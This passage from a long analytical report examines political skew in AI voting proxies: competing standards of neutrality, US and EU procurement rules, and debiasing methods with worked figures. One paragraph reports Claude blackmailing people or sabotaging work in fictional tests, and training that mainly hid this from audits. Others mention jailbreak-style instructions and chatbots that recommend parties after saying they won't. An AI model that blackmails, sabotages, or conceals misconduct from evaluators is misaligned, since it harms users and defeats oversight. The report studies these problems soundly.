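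The most worrying cases for a proxy are those where a user's group and stated opinion conflict. When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right, following the group stereotype over the user's own words. The exact size of these shifts is uncertain because the three graders agreed less when the model was given both the group and the opinion.

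Fu and colleagues asked for commentary, not for a vote on the user's behalf. An adviser that shifts toward the user's opinion is sycophantic, but a delegate is supposed to do so. Qwen3-32B hardly reacted to stated opinions, which looks good in a test for sycophancy but would be a serious fault in a delegate. A company that picks the least sycophantic model could therefore end up with the proxy that responds least to its users' opinions.

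### A test for proxies

An audit of the default stance isn't enough to predict a proxy's skew, because the skew also depends on w, the weight of the default in the proxy's answer. Suppose an audit finds a default stance of 90% support for a proposal, and the represented people's average support is 50%. The skew is 2 points if the default makes up 5% of each proxy's answer (w = 0.05), and 20 points if it makes up half. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that the default itself may also change once the model is told whom it represents.

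Their results also suggest that some lean toward Democrats remains. With a conservative asker, the models were still closer to Democrats on 14% to 43% of the questions, while with a progressive asker they were closer to Republicans on only 7% to 15%. But the models were giving their own views, not voting for the asker, so a proxy might show less of this lean.

A better test would start with real people whose choices the testers know. For each conservative, the testers would recruit a liberal of similar age and education who had given their proxy the same amount of information. The two should also be equally consistent when they answer the same questions twice. Without this matching, a gap between the groups might only mean that one group is easier to predict, which is the problem Gudiño and colleagues couldn't resolve in Brazil.

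Participants would vote on new proposals before seeing their proxies' votes. The proxies would then vote on the same proposals, presented in the real ballot's wording and format and in several alternatives. The sample should include many people who disagree with their own party, since their results would show whether a proxy votes according to the person's own views or a stereotype of their party. Comparing these proxies with a second set given only each person's party would show how much the personal information adds.

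The results should count wrong votes separately for each group and in each direction. Suppose the test includes 400 conservatives and 400 liberals, and the proxies get 75% of the votes right in both groups:

| Group | False yeses | False noes | Accuracy | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 70 | 30 | 75% | +10 points |
| Liberals | 50 | 50 | 75% | 0 points |

The proxies are equally accurate for both groups, but they overstate conservatives' support by 10 points. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error for the skew is about 5 points. With 100, it would be about 10 points, so a test that small could easily miss the skew.

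This test works only for delegates. A trustee, or a chatbot that advises undecided voters, has no vote to match, so its testers would first have to decide what counts as a fair answer.

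## Choosing a standard of neutrality

A bias test can only measure how far a model's answers are from some standard. Testers agree on the standard for arithmetic or dates, but they have to choose one for questions that depend partly on values, such as whether a city should freeze rents. A model that looks neutral by one standard can look biased by another. Testers use five standards: the represented person's own view, the distribution of views in the population, equal treatment of opposing sides, expert consensus, and refusal to take a side.

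### Five standards

Schneier and Sanders judge a proxy by the represented person's own view. This protects people's right to decide for themselves, even if almost everyone else disagrees with them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach, "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors each user's bias. Developers then don't have to impose one bias on everybody, but the system may reinforce what users already believe and shield them from opposing views. That risk is a stronger objection to a chatbot that explains the news than to a proxy that votes after its user has made up their mind. For a proxy, the bigger difficulty is that some people have no settled view to mirror.

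Under the population standard, a model should support a policy as often as the public does. Santurkar and colleagues measured distance from this standard by comparing models with opinion polls, and Huang and colleagues applied a related idea by letting a sample of the public write a chatbot's principles. The standard prevents a few developers from replacing the public's views with their own. However, it makes a popular prejudice the correct answer, and someone still has to decide whether the population is a city, a country or everyone who uses the model. It also doesn't measure whether any particular person gets the right vote.

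Anthropic tests for equal treatment with paired requests, which check whether a model helps both sides equally well. Fisher and colleagues' version of equal treatment is "reasonable pluralism", where a model presents every reasonable view. They take the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a liberal democracy will always contain reasonable views that conflict. Presenting all of these views protects small groups, whose arguments are included however few people hold them. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and giving a weak claim the same space as a strong one can mislead readers.

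Fisher and colleagues had to choose a standard of neutrality when they tested several models. They treated 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as settled, so they wanted the models to respond to them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of the statements and avoided answering on another 16.7%. Counting these responses as faults depends on the researchers' view that human rights are not open to debate. They acknowledge that their choices of desired response were subjective.

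Expert consensus protects people from serious factual mistakes. *From Delegates to Trustees* used it to defend trustee voting on subjects such as vaccines. But experts know more about a policy's consequences than about how much each consequence should matter to someone else. If experts agree that a carbon tax would cut emissions by 10% and cost a typical household $300 a year, a poor family and a professor could accept both figures and still vote differently. Experts may also lean one way politically, as the immigration researchers in Borjas and Breznau's study did.

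In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court made refusal a legal requirement by banning chatbots from giving voting advice, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). Refusal protects voters from biases that nobody has measured and from deliberate persuasion. Erikson cites a study in which some Canadians and Americans changed their planned vote after talking to chatbots instructed to promote a party.

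Erikson nevertheless opposes a blanket ban. Established websites that match voters with parties mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can answer people at any level of knowledge, so a ban could hurt the least informed voters most. Nearly 5% of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections in May 2026. Erikson also notes that Claude and ChatGPT often say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. A proxy that refuses to take a side has to abstain, which defeats the purpose of having one.

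### One adviser, three results

Suppose that 60% of a population supports a measure and 80% of experts do, while an AI adviser gives each side equal weight. If equal weight counts as 50% support, then

distance = |adviser's support − support required by the standard|

The first row of the table shows this adviser. The other rows show what happens if its developer corrects it to match the population or the experts.

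| Adviser's support | Distance from equal treatment | Distance from the population | Distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| 60% | 10 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 30 points | 20 points | 0 points |

The original adviser treats the sides equally but matches neither the population nor the experts. Adjusting it to match the population also brings it closer to the experts, but it then no longer treats the sides equally. Adjusting it to match the experts instead moves it from 10 points below the population to 20 points above it.

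No answer can satisfy two of these standards at once. Equal treatment and the experts are 30 points apart, so an adviser's distances from the two must add up to at least 30 points. A developer could choose the answer with the smallest total distance from all three standards, which is 60% here, but giving them equal importance is another contestable choice.

The represented person's own view doesn't fit in the table, because it requires 100% support for some people and 0% for others. An adviser that reports 60% to everybody is 40 points off for each supporter and 60 points off for each opponent, or 48 points on average. Reporting 100% to everybody lowers the average to 40, so the best single answer by this standard ignores the minority completely.

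Faithful proxies avoid the problem by answering differently for different people. For every 100 people, they cast 60 yeses and 40 noes, which matches the population exactly, so a developer who gets each person right doesn't need the population standard. A company that handed out 60 yeses at random would also meet that standard, but may give the wrong answer for almost half its users.

### Whether neutrality is possible

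Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible for any AI system. Moderate views are a political position too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. The idea of neutrality also depends on values such as tolerance and civility. Declining to act isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a system was neutral, since the consequences of its answers are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know its makers' intentions. There are also technical obstacles, because people produce and select the training data, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided answer in a particular case.

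The technical arguments show that neutrality is difficult, not that it's impossible. The lack of a neutral midpoint is a serious problem for tests that place a model on a left-right scale, but less serious for tests that compare how well the model helps each side. Fisher and colleagues concede that a limited form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. This form requires only that political principles be justified without assuming that one idea of the good life is superior.

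They don't conclude that developers should give up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. They judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear and impartial between viewpoints, and whether it leaves users in control. None of the eight meets all five criteria. These are their ratings for four of them:

| Approach | Useful | Safe | Clear | Impartial | User in control |
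|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality (same answer whoever asks) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality (mirrors the user) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Uniform neutrality gets the best ratings, though these are judgments rather than measurements. But a delegate has to violate this standard, because its answers should depend on whom it represents. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that uniform answers may serve people poorly when they want a candidate recommended. A delegate can still treat people equally by representing conservatives as accurately as liberals.

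A developer who aims only to approximate neutrality still has to specify a standard to say whether a model has become more neutral. In the example above, an adviser that moves from 50% to 60% gets closer to neutrality by the population standard but further from it by equal treatment.

They also propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions and list possible sources, including the training data and the make-up of the development and evaluation teams. Judging by Cowgill and colleagues' trial, information about the data would probably be more useful than information about the teams. A label would help people choose between systems, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence even people who know about its bias.

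### Whether a proxy escapes the problem

The strongest reply to Fisher and colleagues is that a proxy serves one person and can aim for the choice that person would make after thinking it over. A public chatbot has no such target because it serves millions of people who disagree. A socialist's proxy should be as far left as the socialist, so the lack of a neutral point between left and right doesn't matter. Testers can also check a proxy by comparing its votes with the person's own.

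This standard works well for people with firm views, but less well for people who haven't thought about the question. The very long ballots that Schneier and Sanders imagine would leave many voters in that position. Their AI Frontiers excerpt also describes a view, which they trace to Aristotle, that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate. If that view is right, a proxy may have no preference to discover on a question its voter has never discussed.

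When people have no view on a measure, their proxies can decide the vote. Suppose 30% of people support a measure, 20% oppose it and 50% have no view. If the proxies for that 50% abstain, the measure gets 60% of the votes cast. If they all vote yes it gets 80%, and if they all vote no it gets 30%. Abstaining seems fairest, since it leaves the decision to people who have an opinion. But if the rules require support from half of all eligible voters, an abstention has the same effect as a no. A proxy for an unconscious patient can't abstain, because the doctors will either attempt resuscitation or not.

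The proxy could ask the voter instead, but its explanation of the question may then shape the answer. Schneier and Sanders warn that people who believe an AI's account of their preferences could lose their own convictions. Their suggestion that a proxy show its guess and ask for a correction carries this risk. If voters with no view accept the guess, the proxy will count each acceptance as a correct prediction, so its accuracy will appear to rise even if it is steering them all in the same direction.

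Inconsistent preferences cause a different problem. A voter may want lower taxes, higher spending on schools and a balanced budget. A proxy that votes yes to all three matches the voter's wishes on each vote, but the three measures may be impossible to carry out together. Choosing a workable combination requires knowing which measure the voter would give up, and the voter may never have considered that. People also change their answers for no obvious reason, as participants in the survey behind the Columbia twins did. A tester can ask people each question twice and score the proxy separately on the stable answers, but this doesn't settle how the proxy should vote where the answers changed.

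The hardest case is a voter who would change their mind if they knew more. Suppose someone opposes a bus lane because they believe it will cost $50 million, when the real figure is $5 million. Voting yes on their behalf may be closer to their considered choice than voting no. But most voters lack more than one fact, and someone has to choose what else to tell them. An accurate briefing might persuade them to vote yes if it begins with road accidents, or no if it begins with lost parking spaces, so people would still have to agree on what makes a briefing neutral.

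Researchers could measure how much informed opinion depends on the briefing by randomly giving people different accurate briefings and recording their votes. If 70% support a bus lane after one briefing and 68% after the other, informed opinion is a fairly stable target. If the figures are 70% and 40%, whoever writes the briefing largely determines the result.

The reply to Fisher and colleagues therefore only partly succeeds. A proxy can follow its person's stable views without being neutral about them. Where it finds no stable views, it needs to rely on expert consensus for factual questions and treat the arguments equally when presenting them. If the person still has no preference, it should abstain where the rules allow. Schneier and Sanders also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations. Animals and future generations can't make a considered choice to compare with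 the proxy's, so their proxies would have to be trustees from the start.

### The American rules

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity on factual questions, which is close to the standard of expert consensus. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The quoted sentence gives no example from the right, so its wording isn't even-handed.

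The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This exception would allow a proxy that votes as its user asks. The word "intentionally" would allow much more, because a developer whose model acquired a political lean by accident would not break the rule. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained only to prefer true statements usually still favoured left-leaning ones. An agency that suspected a deliberate lean would have to establish the developer's intent, which Fisher and colleagues consider impossible to know fully.

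The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract requirements on 11 December. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no passing score and doesn't require a particular test, so a vendor could report whichever test makes its model look best. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

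Both documents were still in force in late October 2026, but agencies were applying them differently. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, had dropped most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" from its standard contract clause, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

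The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" under the GSA clause, and can suspend its use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'*. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its purchasing staff that following the order and the guidance was mandatory, and gave them template contract wording, Harper reports. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

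### The European rules

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. It doesn't mention political neutrality. The data must be "sufficiently representative", including of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. This resembles the population standard but applies to the data, not the model's answers. A developer could use representative data and still skew the answers by tuning the model on the majority's choices.

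Article 10 is binding, unlike the Act's voluntary codes on diverse teams, but it may not cover every AI proxy. The list of high-risk uses that the EU adopted in 2024 includes systems intended to influence how people vote. That could cover a chatbot built to give voting advice, but it's less clear that it covers a delegate that only carries out its voter's wishes, or a general chatbot that voters happen to consult.

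The amendments of July 2026 postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Most systems for listed uses that reach the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive, but testers need to know who is conservative to compare conservatives' votes with those of their proxies. The Act previously allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Orrick explains that the amendments extend this permission to other AI models and systems. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the use must be strictly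 necessary, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for the purpose. There is a good case that a test of voting proxies meets that condition, because invented voters have no real choices to compare with a proxy's. The new permission doesn't require developers to run such a test.

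## Training the skew out of a model

A developer who has chosen a standard can try to train the model to meet it, either by moving the default stance or by reducing w, the default's share of the proxy's answer. Moving the default can correct only the vote total, but reducing w to zero would correct everyone's proxy, whatever the default. Most published methods adjust the default.

### Rebalancing the examples

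The most obvious method is to change the political balance of the examples used in tuning. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) tested this on AI agents that each answered for a real person. Tilting the examples toward one side made the agents of people on the other side less accurate, and didn't consistently help the agents of people on the favored side. The harm was greater for right-wing people's agents, which became much less accurate when the examples had a progressive tilt. A developer who finds that conservatives have poor proxies may therefore gain little by adding conservative examples, and could make other people's proxies worse.

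The agents also misplaced people when the researchers used their default data. Agents for right-wing people were too left-wing, while agents for people on the left and in the centre were too right-wing and too conservative. The conservative data produced a similar pattern, so the researchers suggest the shift may come from the underlying model's earlier tuning. This is consistent with the Brazilian study, where training on equal numbers from each group didn't close the gaps in accuracy.

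### Rewarding equal treatment

A developer can instead reward the model for treating opposing sides alike. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, using a method they call Political Consistency Training. They studied bias that a reader can't see in a single answer. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long and forceful critique of Christianity when asked for one, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular laws and movements. Either answer might be defensible if the model treated both religions that way.

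Their benchmark has 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, gun control and Second Amendment rights, or the grocery chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. The model has to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, in response to five forms of request, which makes 1,000 pairs of answers. Two AI judges then score them:

- The sentiment judge compares the two answers in a pair and looks for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as hedging one side's claims while stating the other side's flatly. It finds no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
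- The helpfulness judge scores each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

Either score alone is easy to raise in the wrong way. A model that hedges everything will treat both sides alike but help neither. Claude 3 Opus came close to this, scoring 48.6% for sentiment consistency, the best result of any commercial model, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that readily argues for whatever the user proposes will be helpful but treat the two sides less consistently. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 82.9% for helpfulness but 31.1% for sentiment consistency.

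Phan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on both goals at once. They used about 1,000 prompts based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half asked how good or bad a particular left- or right-wing position was, and the model earned more for answering fully and lost points for refusing or hedging. The other half were neutral requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge placed the model's answer on a scale between the two and also scored its helpfulness, and the reward was

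reward = balance points × helpfulness points

An answer at the midpoint gets 4 balance points, one with a slight lean gets 2, and one at either end gets 1. A helpful answer gets 3 helpfulness points, a noncommittal one gets 1, and a broken one gets 0. The last column below shows the result of adding the two scores instead.

| Answer | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 12 | 7 |
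| Slight lean, helpful | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced, on the fence | 4 | 5 |
| Strong lean, helpful | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced, broken | 0 | 4 |

If the scores for balance and helpfulness were added, a broken answer would get more than half the maximum reward for balance alone, and a hedging answer would score as well as a helpful one with a slight lean. When the scores are multiplied, balance adds nothing to the reward unless the answer also gives the user some help. Hedging still scores slightly higher than a helpful answer with a strong lean, which is one reason the other half of the training has to penalise it.

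| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model scored higher on both measures than every frontier model Phan and colleagues tested. It is small and needed only about 1,000 prompts, so the commercial models' lower scores are probably due more to what their developers trained for than to any technical barrier.

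A lot of asymmetry remains, however. If slight bias counts as half a point, a score of 61.5% means the judge still found some bias in at least 38.5% of pairs, and possibly as many as 77%. The helpfulness score also has a misleading name. It averages the helpfulness of all the answers, so a model that helped only the left would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped everyone. An average of 95.1% does limit the possible gap, because if one side's answers were perfect, the other side's would still average 90.2%.

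### Whether the training carries over

Phan and colleagues also gave the trained model three tests it had not trained for. On Anthropic's paired political requests, its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. That test resembles the helpfulness half of the training, so some improvement was likely.

The second test was less similar. It makes a model choose between outcomes that affect different people, then uses those choices to estimate how many people from one group the model treats as worth the same as a given number from another. The model's valuations of other racial groups typically differed from its valuation of white people by a factor of about 38 before training and about 3.3 after. For political groups compared with moderates, the factor fell from about 28 to about 5. None of the training prompts asked for such choices, so this is good evidence that the effects spread beyond the benchmark.

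The third test is the closest to a proxy's work, because the model had to choose between American policy proposals. On a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0. That is 38% of the way to zero, but still well on the Democratic side. Phan and colleagues were trying to change how the model treats each side, not which policies it prefers, so this isn't a failure by their own standard. But a voting proxy built on the trained model could summarize every ballot measure fairly and still lean left by default when it votes.

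The definition of balance also came from AI models. If Gemini's right-wing sample answers were more extreme than its left-wing ones, the midpoint would be right of centre. With samples at −4 and +8 on a true political scale, for instance, the model would get the highest reward for answers at +2. Phan and colleagues checked that Gemini's paired samples were clearly distinguishable, but they used another AI model to do so and did not test samples written by people. GPT-5.5 produced the main scores. Three other judges gave the trained model between 45.2% and 59.8% for sentiment, and each ranked it above all the other models it scored. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one judge, although all four could share a bias.

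### Correcting answers as they are written

Changing a model's instructions is easier than retraining it, but may reduce one fault while introducing another. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found that instructions giving a model a kinder personality don't dependably reduce social bias either, and sometimes make it worse.

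Having a model check its own work seems more effective. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, had five open models summarise 100 recordings of debates in the US Congress. An AI judge rated the summaries' neutrality from 1 to 5. The summaries averaged 4.24 with neutral instructions. With instructions that pushed a liberal or conservative slant, the average fell to 2.14 according to the paper's text, though the individual scores it lists average 1.72.

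The researchers tried three remedies against such instructions. Telling the model to set out the arguments on both sides before writing brought the average back to 4.16. Tuning the models on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries brought it to 3.98. In the third remedy, the model wrote a summary, listed the loaded language and partisan framing in it, then rewrote it using that list and the original transcript. Combining this with the first remedy brought the average to 4.56, even against harsher instructions designed to override the models' safeguards.

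This is a different problem from the one Phan and colleagues worked on, because the slant came from the user's instructions. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models' default stances. The score was higher than under neutral instructions (4.56 against 4.24), which may mean that the rewriting also removed some of the models' own slant, but the judge may just have given higher scores to the more careful style.

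The method would also need changes before a delegate could use it, because a conservative's proxy ought to vote as a conservative, and a check that removes "the requested ideological framing" would also remove the voter's views. A delegate could instead check its vote against what the voter has said, much as the summaries were checked against a transcript. This might not help, since Basu found that making GPT-5.2 list a patient's values first made it slightly less responsive to them.

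### Deleting a concept

Another approach changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, its internal state. Researchers can average the states for two kinds of text, such as applications from men and from women, and take the difference between the averages. This gives a direction in the space of possible states. They can then set every state to the same position along that direction:

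edited state = state + (midpoint − position) × direction

Here the direction has length 1, the position is how far the state lies along it, and the midpoint is halfway between the two groups' averages. After the edit, that direction no longer distinguishes men from women.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied this method to models that screen job applicants. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in simple tests. But once the tests included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Editing the race and gender directions reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. The edits also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was the name of a college. Scores on a general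 knowledge test fell by less than half a percent in some models and by up to 3.7% in others.

Results for politics are less consistent. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text in a small Llama model. With that direction removed, the model's text about Bernie Sanders was neutral. But its text on Medicare for All still described the policy as "a step back for patient care", and its text on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests three explanations, all of which could be true: the lean may be spread throughout the model, partisanship may involve several directions, and later stages of the calculation may restore what the edit removed.

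Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, pushed models' states along such directions instead of deleting them. Their main method halved the measured bias on social questions but reduced it by less than 5% on economic ones. The measure was crude because it counted politically associated words, so an answer that attacked "traditional family values" would have counted as conservative.

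### Removed or only hidden

Even a large improvement on a bias measure may leave much of the bias in place. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed this for word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he". They then set that position to zero for words such as "nurse", which removed the measured bias.

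Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had been most biased, half toward each gender. They trained a simple program on 1,000 of them and had it predict the original bias of the other 4,000. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the correction and 50% for random guessing. For embeddings corrected by a second method, it was right 96.5% of the time. "Nurse" was no longer close to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so the program could recover the stereotype from its neighboring words.

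Something similar may happen in modern chatbots. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", to compare a Llama model before and after tuning. The untuned model continued them in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing, while the tuned model listed arguments on both sides. Tuning shrank the spread of the model's partisan scores to less than a quarter of what it had been, but the partisan direction was still there, and strengthening it made the tuned model write partisan text again. Tam found the direction in the tuned model, so the untuned model's scores are harder to interpret. If learning a user's party has the same effect as strengthening the direction, as Tam suspects, a chatbot could pass a neutral audit and still slant its answers once it becomes somebody's proxy.

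Training can also improve a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a different fault, in which Claude sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged their work in fictional tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced misconduct on the tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set to about 1%. But training on situations like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

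Examples in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. They produced the same improvement on the tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a separate audit. Kutasov and colleagues think that learning the reasons for good behaviour carries over to new situations better than copying the behaviour. Political bias may respond differently, and Political Consistency Training did carry over to other tests. But its smallest visible success was on policy choices, the task that differed most from writing about politics and the one where a proxy's skew would do the most harm. A developer who uses this training should also test the model on real votes that were kept out of the training.

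### The pull of the default

A proxy can't represent a socialist or a libertarian without knowing what they tend to believe and why, so hidden political knowledge isn't necessarily a fault in it. Hiring software, by contrast, can do its job without knowing an applicant's gender. Deleting the political knowledge would make the proxy less faithful. The developer instead needs to keep the model's default leaning from influencing the proxy's answers when it is supposed to give someone else's view.

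Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closest to measuring that pull. They tuned copies of three models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions with two possible actions. They then asked new questions in two ways. In one, they let the model choose an action. In the other, they described one side's principle and told the model to follow it, even if it would otherwise recommend something else.

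The models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly every question. With more training, they also became worse at following the other side's principle when told to, including on topics they had not been trained on. A company that tries to correct a left-leaning model by tuning it on right-leaning answers would therefore shift the default, but might make the model a worse proxy for people on the left.

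Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models were refusing to follow the other side or had lost the ability to do so. They showed a model the principle and the two actions, and asked only which action matched. On most of the questions where the model had failed to follow instructions, it also failed to recognise the match. Further training on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to make a model represent people better without first deciding what its default stance should be, which would avoid much of the dispute over neutrality.

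Their test can miss a weaker pull, because it counts a failure only when the model picks the wrong action. Suppose a proxy represents someone completely opposed, and its default is 100% support. Its answer is then 100 × w, which stays on the right side until w passes 0.5. With w = 0.2 it would pass every question, even though the same pull adds 10 points to the total when average support is 50%.

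Other evidence about the strength of the pull is mixed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a finding by Bućan and colleagues that when a model's instructions describe a persona, the persona determines the answer, not the choice of model. That would imply a small w. But the Columbia twins' answers were closer to the default than to those of the people they represented, even though the twins were given hundreds of those people's answers. The results may differ because a clear political persona is easier to imitate than a real person with mixed opinions.

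Developers may not be able to find a model's default political views and delete them on their own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that predicted which tasks the model preferred in its usual assistant role. The same direction also influenced its choices in other roles, including an "evil" one with very different preferences. The paper found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences beneath all the roles. If political views work the same way, deleting the direction that carries the default would also damage the views the model expresses for other people.

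Apparently no published study has measured w for proxies of real people, but an experiment could. Researchers would tune two copies of a model so that their defaults differ slightly, then have both represent the same people with the same information. The people's own views are the same in both cases, so they cancel out:

w = change in the proxies' average answer / change in the default

If the default rises from 50% to 60% and the proxies' average rises from 50% to 52%, w is 0.2. The copies would have to differ only slightly, because Dierking and colleagues' results suggest that heavier tuning would also change w. Repeating the measurement after recognition training would show whether that training weakens the default's pull on real people's proxies or only makes the model better at matching answers to principles.

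## Averaging across builders, models and votes

Training has so far reduced the skew in language models but has not reliably removed it. A developer can also leave the models unchanged and combine their answers, hoping the errors cancel. The answers can come from programs built by different engineers, from several models asked the same question, or from many proxies whose ballots a voting rule turns into one result.

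### What an average can remove

Suppose n models each estimate support for a measure on a scale from 0 to 1. They share a skew of b. Each estimate also has noise with a standard deviation of s, and the noise of any two models has a correlation of r. For the average of their estimates,

expected squared error = b² + s² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

If models share a skew of b = 0.10, and their other errors have a standard deviation of s = 0.30 and a pairwise correlation of r = 0.2, a single model has an expected squared error of 0.100. Averaging ten models lowers it to 0.035 and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.029. No number of models gets it below 0.028, because averaging reduces only the noise that is independent across models. Of that 0.028, 0.010 comes from the skew and 0.018 from mistakes the models tend to make together.

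The correlation also shows how many independent models the group is worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For the hundred models above, this is 4.8. Five models with independent noise would do as well as an unlimited number whose noise is correlated this way.

Correlated noise and skew do equal harm on a single ballot, but skew does more harm over many ballots because it pushes every result the same way. With correlated noise, models might all overstate support for a tax measure and all understate it for a housing measure, and these errors would offset each other over a long list of measures.

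A second formula is often used to argue for diverse teams. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1995:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. The formula is exact for any set of numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that more diversity means less error. Three invented pairs of models show why. Real support is 50% in each case.

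| Estimates | Average | Individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 60% and 80% | 70% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 50% and 90% | 70% | 800 | 400 | 400 |

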